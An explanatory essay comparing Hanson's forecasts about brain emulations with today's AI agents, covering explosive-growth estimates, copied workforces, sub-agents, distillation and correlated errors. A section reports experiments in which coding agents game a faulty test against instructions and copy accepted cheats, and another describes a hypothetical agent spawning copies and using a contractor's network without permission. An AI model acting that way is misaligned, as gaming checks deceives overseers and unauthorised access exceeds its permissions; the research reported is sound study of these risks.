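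This explanation supports Hanson's general conclusion better than his curve-fitting does, because it provides a reason why another acceleration might come and identifies what would trigger it. Karnofsky, who thinks steady acceleration fits the past reasonably well, notes that growth could also become explosive this century if history consists of separate growth modes, but that there is no strong reason for those modes to follow a regular pattern. History is fair evidence that growth can speed up a great deal, but it provides very little basis for predicting whether the next doubling time would be two weeks or two years.

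### Factories that could copy themselves

In his second argument, Hanson estimated that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months. His main example, which Caplan quotes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, is a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. If the other half took as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times longer, it would need about five weeks.

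Real economies grow much more slowly because a factory that makes machines cannot make the people who run them. Investors can add buildings, computers and power stations, but they soon run out of staff. Ems would remove that limit, and so would AI agents with robots to do the physical work. Trammell and Korinek show the effect in its simplest form:

Y = A × K + B × L

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of human workers, and *A* and *B* are their productivities. *A* is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If it is 1 and the economy reinvests everything, the stock of machines at least doubles every year without any new inventions.

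The printer example probably overstates *A*. The printer's other parts, such as motors and electronics, come from factories that need mines, chip plants and power stations of their own, so a fair estimate has to include the whole chain of suppliers. Binder made such an estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. He assumed that machines do all the work and calculated the fastest rate at which the system could expand.

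In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder found that physical output could double about once a year. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small share of total output. With construction delays included, the doubling time was still well under two years. It was 20 months if people consumed half of what the economy produced. These figures are based on production methods designed around human workers. In a later part of the series, Binder let producers change their methods, and his central estimate fell to four to eight months. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the doubling time for robots at around a year with current physical technology.

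Hanson's 2001 growth model, which also predicts how automation affects wages, gives an answer of the same order. Its steady growth rate is

g = (technology growth + α × population growth + γ × fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − γ)

where α, β and γ are the contributions of human labour, ordinary capital and computers. He set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. With technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5% and computer prices halving every two years (a continuous fall of about 35% a year), the formula gives growth of 4.3%. Once computers can replace workers, labour's 0.25 moves to computers and the result becomes

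g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 0.45

Output then doubles every 18 months. Nearly all of this growth comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, growth would be 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before automation.

Small changes to the assumptions greatly change the doubling time. If some jobs stay exclusively human and keep a contribution of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. If all three contributions are a fifth larger, it is less than six months. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering labour's contribution from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without limit.

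Trammell and Korinek get fast growth without relying on cheaper computers. In their model with a fixed supply of land, growth after full automation equals the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. If technology progresses by 1% a year and land's share is 5%, output grows by 20% a year and doubles in about three and a half years. In Hanson's numbers, 23% goes to inputs that the economy cannot increase, which holds growth back much more.

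| Method | Doubling time once machines can replace workers |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating three growth modes | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Working estimate in *The Age of Em* | 1 month |
| Supply-chain tables, improved methods | 4 to 8 months |
| Supply-chain tables, 2017 methods | about 1 year |
| Hanson's 2001 model | 18 months, or from under 6 to 27 in the variants above |
| Fixed land, 5% share, 1% technological progress | about 3.5 years |

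The methods that model production directly mostly give doubling times of months or years. The book's one-month doubling time is several times shorter than Binder's more generous estimate, and its support comes mostly from the historical curve.

### Caplan's bottlenecks

Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the craziest claim in Hanson's book. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, other regulation, natural resources and shortages of good locations. If ems were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace.

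Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably delayed those changes, but people eventually overcame them. He also asked whether governments would keep the obstacles in place if removing them might let a city or nation quickly dominate the world.

Caplan replied to Hanson that monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He accused Hanson of mechanically applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed for. Even if ems arrived, he thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling. He predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

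Hanson's reply shows that bottlenecks need not prevent another acceleration, but it is a weaker defense of a one-month doubling time. By his account, the change to industrial growth lasted from about 1600 to 1900, which gave people generations to change laws, build ports and train engineers. A two-year wait for permits and construction matters little to an economy that doubles every nineteen years, but an economy that doubles every month would have to double 24 times during that wait. Fast ems could draw up plans and settle legal disputes quickly, but concrete would still take as long to harden as it does now.

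The economy would also reach some physical limits early. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold, and that cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If energy use and built-up land grew in step with output, monthly doubling would use up the habitable land in about six months and the sunlight in ten. After that, the economy could grow only by producing much more from the same energy and land. Hanson accepts that very fast growth would soon reach fundamental limits, and his guess that the em era might last only a year or two is consistent with that.

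Caplan has a weaker case when he doubts that growth would even double. Erdil and Besiroglu agree with him that a new technology usually deserves a low prior probability of causing explosive growth, since cars, electricity and computers did not cause it. They make an exception for machines that can replace workers because labour is the one major input that investment cannot increase. Most standard growth models predict a large acceleration once investment can increase it. Caplan could reply that economists estimated those models' parameters from an economy run by humans. This is a version of the Lucas critique, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they are extending the models beyond tested conditions.

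### Erdil and Besiroglu's weighing of the arguments

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output rises in a year to at least 30% above its previous peak. That is about ten times the usual rate, but an economy growing by 30% a year takes 2.6 years to double. Their conclusions are therefore little evidence about whether the economy could double in a month.

They give three arguments in favour. One is the feedback loop Davidson describes, in which more output leads to more workers, who produce more ideas, which raise output again. Another is that the number of digital workers could grow very fast even without new ideas. They estimate that the hardware and power for an AI worker as efficient as a human brain would cost about $15,000, and that growth would be explosive if the world saved at least 20% of its income. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, explosive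 growth looks unlikely at the prices they used, though hardware keeps getting cheaper.

The third argument allows some tasks to remain human. Let *f* be the share of tasks that machines cannot do cheaply, and let ρ be a negative number that is further below zero when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. If machines do all the other tasks in practically unlimited amounts and people move to those that remain, output rises by a factor of

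f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Output rises 100-fold with a tenth of tasks left and ρ at −1, but only eightfold with a quarter left and ρ at −2. Whether the rise counts as explosive growth depends as much on its speed as on its size. If the growth is spread evenly, a 100-fold rise qualifies only if it takes less than about eighteen years, and an eightfold rise only if it takes less than about eight.

They then consider nine objections and judge that each would probably not stop explosive growth. They take five of them more seriously: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that people cannot trust to work unsupervised, and official statistics that miss the growth. On regulation, they point out that England banned machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got the machines and blueprints out anyway, and the government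 had given up on the bans by the 1840s.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the other four objections weaker: research may be harder than expected, people may prefer human-made goods, earlier technologies did not speed up growth, and physics ultimately limits growth. Several of the nine objections depend on how easily one task can substitute for another, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. Davidson had earlier given explosive growth a 30% probability, and in his Open Philanthropy report he called it "plausible but far from certain" by 2100.

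Binder responds to the problem of leftover tasks by arguing that automation frees people to do them. If humans must still do one task in twenty, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more people. At one doubling a year, engineers would have more than four years to automate the remaining tasks. At Hanson's pace of one doubling a month, they would have just over four months, so the argument supports Binder's forecast much better than Hanson's.

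### What ems would add

The forecast of much faster growth requires only that factories can make workers. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, however the machines work. But ems would make the change more sudden and more complete than AI agents seem likely to.

Because a working em could do almost any job its original could, an em economy could move quickly from human labour to labour made in factories. AI agents take over tasks unevenly, so an economy that depends on them may need people at important points for a long time. Caplan's remark about crucial tasks that ems do badly is therefore a more serious objection to a forecast about agents than to one about ems.

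Ems might also count as consumers. If a billion new ems rent hardware and buy entertainment, their spending adds to output just as that of a billion new people would. AI agents, by contrast, have no households. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that, if economists leave out what AIs consume, explosive growth has to come from much higher consumption per human, which may be harder than adding more consumers at the same standard of living. Binder avoids the question by measuring physical output. His automated economy mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, and he expects prices to change so much that GDP could become misleading.

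### Output and research in 2026

World output shows no sign of such an acceleration yet. In August 2026, Binder put the current doubling time of physical output at a few decades. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

The feedback from AI to better AI should appear first in AI research. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, described AI's help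 in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. These statements could both be true, because AI may now be doing work that would otherwise have required more staff, so that progress has kept its earlier pace when it might have slowed.

None of this contradicts the growth models, which predict dramatic acceleration only after machines can do most work. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if automation advances at a constant rate and tasks depend on one another, most of the extra growth comes near the end of automation, as the last bottlenecks disappear. Faster AI research might not be enough to cause this acceleration. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone has uncertain effects on growth, whereas automating production has large ones.

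Even once AI can do all cognitive work, Binder expects world output to take several years to double for the first time, because the world has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production should therefore accelerate well before world output does. Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and they think it could double in about a year once AI can supply the labour.

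## The forecast of a workforce copied from a few originals

If factories can make workers as easily as machines, employers have to choose whom to copy, and Hanson expects them to choose very few people. In his chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies descended from one scanned person. He thinks typical ems would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He told Klein in 2016 that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

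Today's AI agents are copied from even fewer originals, so we can already compare them with Hanson's forecasts of how a copied workforce would operate. Some forecasts depend only on copying, while others depend on how human minds tire, age and learn.

### Training one worker and copying her

Hanson told Gizmodo that one well-trained em lawyer could become a billion good lawyers. The premise is that copies are cheap and keep everything the original has learned.

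Under the same premise, Hanson expects firms to want workers who vary little and trainees who vary a lot. Suppose a firm trains 1,000 ems whose output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. The best of them will typically produce about 65% more than average. If the firm makes a million copies of that em, each copy has to earn back only a thousandth of the cost of training one em. With a standard deviation of 10%, the best trainee would typically produce only about 32% more than average.

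In his 1994 essay, Hanson added that a large number of standardised workers might build a reputation more easily. A client who liked one copy's contracts would know what to expect from the next.

AI fits this forecast well, because one training run can supply millions of instances. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companies that build their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from companies that customise models built by others. A law firm and a hospital could therefore buy agents from different suppliers and get the same underlying model.

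A handful of developers supply most of the strongest AI models, so the supply is far more concentrated than it would be among Hanson's thousand clans. His clans would stay fairly numerous because the best lawyer is seldom the best programmer, and nobody could combine the two in one mind. AI developers can train one model to do both jobs, and each training run costs so much that few companies can afford to compete.

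Models also leave the workforce differently from ems. Hanson expects em minds to become inflexible with experience, so each copy's useful career lasts perhaps a century of subjective time. Firms could gradually replace inflexible copies with fresher ones. A model doesn't age, but its developer can replace every instance at once. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, then brought one back for paying users after complaints. Unlike the em lawyer, a model also has no say in how many copies its owner runs.

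### Copying teams and firms

Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams too, which he called "team families" in 1994. Where customers need many similar teams, the members would start together, end or retire together, and mostly socialise with one another. In more specialised trades, colleagues would join and leave separately. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* explains that a team could draw its members from whichever clans worked best together. The forecast depends on much of a team's value coming from what its members have learned about working together.

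Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and history, applies the same reasoning to entire companies. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing all of Google's 30,000 middle managers. He gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He borrows an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies don't copy themselves until the copies fill every market. Branwen answers that companies are made of people, who can't be copied. A company made of software could copy its staff, habits and records together, so the best companies could multiply.

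Hadfield and Koh also think several limits on the size of firms come from human nature. People communicate slowly, know more than they can explain, and often prefer not to work. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few very large firms operating across industries. Patel doubts that a single firm would take over everything, because its planners would still need profits and losses to judge whether their plans were working.

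A team of AI agents is already easy to copy because it consists of a model, written instructions for each role, and some shared files. But Hanson expects good em teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking, and a developer who gives one model several job titles gets little of that variety.

### Spurs and sub-agents

Hanson expects spurs, copies made for a single short task, to do most em work, and many jobs would take about an hour of the spur's own time. He bases this estimate on studies of mental fatigue, in a passage that Alexander quotes at Slate Star Codex. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute during work and recovers by about 1% a minute during rest. After an hour a worker has lost 6% and needs a six-minute break, but a spur can finish then and skip the break.

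Hanson says that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Skipping breaks saves only about a tenth of the cost, so most of the saving must come from skipping sleep and leisure. He suggests that ems might work 12 hours a day. If they also take one day off a week, each needs 168 hours of hardware for 72 hours of work, or 2.3 hours for every hour worked. A spur needs hardware only while it works. Alexander takes this further by imagining a surgeon who sleeps for one night before the hospital saves a copy of her. Whenever the working copy tires, the hospital deletes it and starts a new one from the saved copy, so she never needs to sleep again.

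Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed something similar in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He suggested saving emulations regularly, finding the moment when each worked best, and starting every short task from that saved state. If a task needed background reading, the firm could save the emulation again after the reading and copy that version. He thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of less than an hour.

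Agents now use sub-agents much as emulations would use spurs, but for different reasons. A main agent splits a job into parts, starts a separate instance for each, reads the reports and closes the instances. Sub-agents are useful because they can work at the same time, and because models tend to perform worse as the text they have to keep track of grows. A new instance avoids that decline, which is a little like fatigue. Ending an agent saves little, because it doesn't sleep and uses almost no computing while it waits. A sub-agent usually has only the instructions it was given, whereas a spur remembers everything its original knew a moment earlier.

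Hanson accepts that firms using spurs would lose whatever the spurs learned, and most AI instances likewise keep little from a task except notes. Hanson and Patel disagree about whether firms could combine what separate copies learn. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different jobs. He also thought the best all-round copy might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Patel expects a central AI to send out specialised copies and absorb what they learn.

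Hanson's objection follows from his assumption that minds are closed units, which already looks doubtful for AI. A developer can train the next model on records from many instances, which is a slow and expensive form of merging. The instances that did the work don't benefit, but the developer recovers some of the experience that an em firm would lose.

### Faster managers

Hanson expects ems' speeds to vary with their jobs. Managers and programmers would run fast, most working ems would run at around a thousand times human speed, and speeds would cluster at levels about eight times apart. He assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed, and that one em can coordinate many tasks more easily than several ems can. If each worker needs an hour of a manager's attention a week, a manager who works 40 hours can supervise 40 workers. A manager who runs eight times faster than the workers can supervise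 320. She costs as much as eight ordinary managers but avoids the meetings those eight would need.

Agents offer this choice over a narrower range. A language model writes each piece of text after reading the previous ones, so a customer can't get an answer a thousand times sooner by paying a thousand times more. Customers can usually adjust how long a model reasons before it answers, which fits Patel's version of the forecast better. He suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions. Patel's executive would use the money to compare thousands of plans, whereas Hanson's would use it to supervise more people.

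### Stolen copies

If a worker is a computer file, a thief who steals one copy can make more. In 1994 Hanson warned that an em who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. He expected ems to be wary of travelling as data and perhaps to prefer bodies whose skulls would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Shulman thought that pirating ems would be more tempting than pirating ordinary software, because labour would be a much larger share of business costs. Hanson adds that some ems would let anyone copy and run them, much as some AI developers publish their models today.

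Thieves could steal a private model in the same way, by copying the file. But AI companies also argue over distillation, which Hanson's forecast leaves out. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from someone else's model and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer doesn't need the original file and can get the answers by signing up as a customer. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models in this way, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

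Hanson's assumption that minds are closed explains the omission. If nobody can build a mind without scanning a brain, a rival can read every contract an em lawyer has written and still be unable to make another lawyer. With AI, a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, although the imitator may be worse than the original at work those answers did not cover. An AI company can't protect its model just by keeping the file secure, because it sells the outputs that a rival needs to imitate it.

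Patel expects intellectual property to become more valuable once labour is easy to copy. General Motors can hire engineers from Tesla, but that would not give it the driving data Tesla used to train its software. This seems right about private data, but distillation makes it less certain that a company can stop others from copying the skills of a model it sells to the public.

### Copies that think alike

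Hanson's worry that copies would think too much alike for creative trades also applies to routine work, because employers often rely on one person to catch another's mistakes.

If *n* workers estimate the same quantity, each with a typical error σ, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, then the typical error of their average is

σ × √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

Suppose that 100 valuers are each typically wrong by $10,000 about the price of a building. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by $1,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about $7,100, and adding more valuers cannot reduce this below $7,071. Copies of a team also share errors. Four people who think differently may catch one another's errors, but a thousand copies of that team will all miss whatever the original four missed.

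Hadfield and Koh apply this point to the whole economy. When many firms use copies of one agent, the copies' mistakes may not cancel out. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a related example. About $1 trillion of share value vanished within 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse. The crash involved programs from many firms, so it is better evidence that programs can amplify one another's reactions than that copies make the same mistake.

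Using several models may help less than one would hope. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that chose their wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, whereas Hanson's clans would begin with different people.

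### How cheating spread among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a different way for copies to fail together. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to alter the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer. The experiments ran 20,111 agents on six commercial models, 16,129 of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

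When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's submission from the previous round. The system labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty file and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did.

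Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. The table shows Luna's results from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team file and the sentence about acceptance | 33% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
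| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably true. Agents may take the accepted label as permission, and the cheat may simply show them code that works. The drop from about 95% to 68% after the audit note supports the first explanation, because the code had not changed. The second would explain why a third of agents still cheated after a reviewer had seen the cheat and almost always rejected it.

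Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they warned the team early. When a file without labels contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After the system had accepted a cheat, a single warning reduced cheating much less. A note that an honest agent left beside its own code had almost no effect.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. It was 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

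One accepted cheat affected other models differently. It raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 but only from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

These experiments are strong evidence that an accepted cheat can change how an agent behaves, since Vaid could vary one detail at a time. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real workplaces, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest program could pass.

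### Whether the analysis of ems foresaw this

The 1994 essay predicted that copies would share blind spots. They would have these even if they never met. Luna agents mostly obeyed the rule when alone and broke it after reading one another's work. Hanson and Shulman both discussed misconduct among copies, but neither seems to have expected an ordinary acceptance check to spread it.

Hanson worried more about nepotism within clans. Vaid's AI reviewer offers a small test of this, because it ran on the same model as the workers it judged. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it showed little sign of favouring copies of itself.

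Shulman's plan for keeping copies trustworthy looks half right. He proposed testing one saved emulation exhaustively, making any number of copies, and deleting each before its experiences could change its values. Hanson similarly expects employers to test ems in simulations that the ems can't tell from real life. But testing Luna alone would have shown 7% cheating and little about what happened once agents could see that a cheat had been accepted. A useful test would have to include the other copies and the records they share.

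Starting afresh with a new agent worked better. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had also come with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. Forgetting is a drawback of spurs and sub-agents, but here it removed most of the increase in cheating. It would not help if the new agent opened a shared file that still contained the cheat.

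The results also count against Patel's claim that a firm staffed by copies would have no principal-agent problem, meaning no workers who pursue goals other than their employer's. Vaid's agents ran on one model and had the same rule in their instructions, but most of them still followed an accepted cheat. Copies may agree closely with one another and still all disobey their employer.

If a developer can retrain a model to be less willing to copy cheats, every new instance has the improvement at once. Hanson's em firms would lack this remedy because they employ closed minds, so they would have to find a more honest person to scan. Claude Opus 5.5's record suggests that such training may be possible. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

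## Forecasts that depend on human motives

Hanson's assumption that nobody can redesign a mind also lets him describe ems' private lives. Ems would then have human minds, so he applies to them what psychologists and sociologists have found about families, tiredness, ageing, love and work. The introduction to *The Age of Em* lists dozens of ways ems would differ from us, such as being more patient, less neurotic and more likely to rise early.

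Most of these forecasts rely on regularities measured on today's humans, the kind of evidence most exposed to the Lucas critique. Caplan thought they would fail because employers would copy unusual people, while Alexander thought employers would alter whomever they copied, which would also make the forecasts fail.

### Clans and legal responsibility

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families, or than identical twins trust each other. In his chapter summaries, clans raise money, bargain over wages, buy goods in bulk and take part in politics. A clan would also be legally liable for what its members did, so it would police them to protect its reputation. It could advise a member on changing jobs by looking up how other copies had fared. Members would avoid arguing or competing with one another, and might bond better if they seldom met.

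Clanmates share a name and a childhood, so Hanson thinks ems would take the clan for granted and build their identities around their jobs and teams. His chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) adds that clans would work together to show off their members' shared abilities.

Twins are the closest human comparison, but still a loose one, because they grow up together, whereas two members of a large clan might never meet. The forecast about legal liability depends less on psychology. Courts want a defendant who can pay and who can control the wrongdoer, and a clan might do both regardless of how its members felt about one another.

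Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask who should be held responsible for what AI agents do. They imagine an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and brings in agents built on other models. Months later the FBI finds that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. Common origin, which defines a clan, is not enough to decide this, because copies may pursue different goals and agents built on different models may share one. Goals matter here because a penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with them.

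Arbel and colleagues propose a company that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property and be sued. Each of its official actions would need a digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the company and its owners. The AI in charge would have reason to lend its authority only to agents that shared its goals, since it could lose the money and computing it needed if it chose wrongly. Companies that chose badly would go bankrupt. They expect the surviving companies to behave as if they had one set of goals, and to take care when harm would be expensive.

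This gives the clan's legal role to an organisation held together by property, so copies need not feel loyal to each other. But the sorting works only after some companies have failed, and a company with few assets can do more damage than it can pay for.

### Fatigue, age and leisure

The fatigue rates behind Hanson's one-hour spurs (0.1% lost per minute of work, 1% regained per minute of rest) determine the share of time spent resting, but not how often to rest. Ten minutes of work with a one-minute break and two hours of work with a twelve-minute break both fit these rates, but the shorter cycle keeps the worker fresher. The ideal length of a work period must also depend on the time and effort needed to start a task.

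Suppose a spur spends *c* minutes reading its instructions and then works for *T* minutes. Its average loss from fatigue is half its final loss, so its output per minute of hardware time is

T × (1 − 0.0005 × T) / (T + c)

The best working time is about an hour if instructions take two minutes (*c* = 2), and about two hours if they take eight. Hanson's figure of an hour is therefore reasonable for workers who tire as we do. If employers could halve the rate of fatigue, the best time with two minutes of instructions would rise to nearly an hour and a half.

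In a passage that Alexander quotes at Slate Star Codex, Hanson draws on research into artists for his forecast about age. Experimental painters tend to do their best work between 46 and 52, and conceptual painters between 24 and 34. Novelists and film directors show a similar gap. According to NBER's *The Two Life Cycles of Human Creativity*, experimental artists usually need long periods of trial and error to make major innovations, while conceptual artists plan in detail and can have a breakthrough at any age.

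Hanson concludes that nearly all working ems would be close to the peak age for their job. This follows easily from copying, since a firm can save a worker at her peak and make every copy from that version. His estimate that the peak falls somewhere between 50 and a few centuries of subjective life has less support, because nobody has studied a 150-year-old worker. He also expects ems to lie less, commit fewer crimes and prefer peace to excitement because they would be old. If the best programmers peak as early as conceptual painters, however, a large part of the workforce might remain thirty years old.

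Robin Hanson expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours a day, and in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people have worked this much before. Men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and six twelve-hour days come to 72 hours.

Copying could also make leisure very cheap. Alexander imagines an em who spends every day on holiday. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, puts them to work for a day and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, though the firm pays for only one day off per thousand days of work. This works only if remembering a holiday motivates people about as well as looking forward to one, and if the copies don't resent finding themselves at the office.

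### Romance and values

Hanson expects ems to keep wanting sex and lasting relationships, even though they do not need sex to reproduce. Older copies might arrange matches, since they would know how the same pairing had turned out before. If employers wanted more workers of one sex, partners of the other sex could run slowly to save money and speed up when the couple met. An em who became lovesick might be replaced by a version saved earlier. In his Bet On It blog post *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan calls talk of ems' love lives and religion "silly" because he expects ems to be much like any other AI.

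Hanson also predicts that ems would have fairly conservative values. He reports in his chapter on culture that people in poor countries tend to value authority and respect for parents more, while people in rich countries tend to value trust, imagination and acceptance of divorce more. Ems would earn little, so he expects them to resemble farmers more than modern city-dwellers. Caplan objected in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that richer people are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied that he had been discussing the wealth of nations and had explained which kind of conservatism he meant.

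But even a reliable correlation across nations may not apply to ems, because it doesn't show how wealth makes people liberal. An em who earns just enough to run has little money, yet she is never hungry or physically ill, and she lives in virtual luxury. Ems should be liberal if wealth works by removing the fear of hunger and disease, but conservative if it works by leaving people money to spend as they like.

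### Whether employers would copy the most obedient people

Caplan argued at Bet On It that ems would be docile. He thinks most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. The first employers could choose which brains to copy and how to treat the copies, including whether to enslave them. In *Robin's Turing Test* he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't need to spend resources frightening them. He expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves with little human personality.

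Hanson replies that the best guide to what ems would be like is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not docile. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he reports that psychologists link docility most strongly with neuroticism, which lowers productivity in most jobs. He also expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the first ems would be successful volunteers from a world that banned slavery. They would be unlikely to agree to become slaves.

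In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson argues that employers would value docility above other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Slavery would then have a large cost that free labour avoided, so firms with free workers might outcompete those using slaves.

The comparison with today's most productive people is weaker than it looks. They succeeded in economies that favour ambition because workers can quit and keep much of what they earn. An owner who kept all the proceeds might prefer a different kind of worker.

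Employers might also lose very little productivity by selecting for docility. Suppose that productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, that it is unrelated to docility, and that employers copy the most productive thousand of eight billion people. The least productive of the thousand would produce about twice the average. That figure would fall by about 4% if employers considered only the most docile tenth of humanity, and by about 15% if they considered only the most docile thousandth. Hanson's argument therefore requires that docility substantially reduces productivity, not just that it is rare among successful people. He does argue this for jobs that require initiative, creativity or persuasion.

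The dispute between Hanson and Caplan depends largely on who owns the copies. If ems own themselves, as the contract lawyer does in the 1994 essay, the people copied most will be those who are willing to be copied and good at winning work. If employers own them, obedience matters much more. Even in Hanson's version, typical ems are agreeable workaholics who love their jobs, so he and Caplan disagree mainly about how much private life ems would have.

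### Pain as an incentive

In his book, Hanson reasons that employers today almost never use pain to motivate people in advanced jobs, so pain is probably not very useful there. Caplan points out that those workers can quit if an employer hurts them, so the rarity of pain today is weak evidence about workers who cannot leave. This is a good objection and a small example of the Lucas critique.

Caplan's main example is the Soviet nuclear programme. He argues that Stalin's leading scientists built a bomb quickly while in fear of execution, so terror can motivate even complex work. But spies had also given the scientists an American design, and the state rewarded the leading ones lavishly. The United States had built its bomb in about three years without threatening to kill its scientists. The Soviet case shows that frightened people can do difficult work, but not that fear made them better at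 it.

Hanson answered that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was not known for high productivity. Caplan agreed, but said the camps existed mainly to crush enemies, so they are a poor test of what a profit-seeking owner could achieve.

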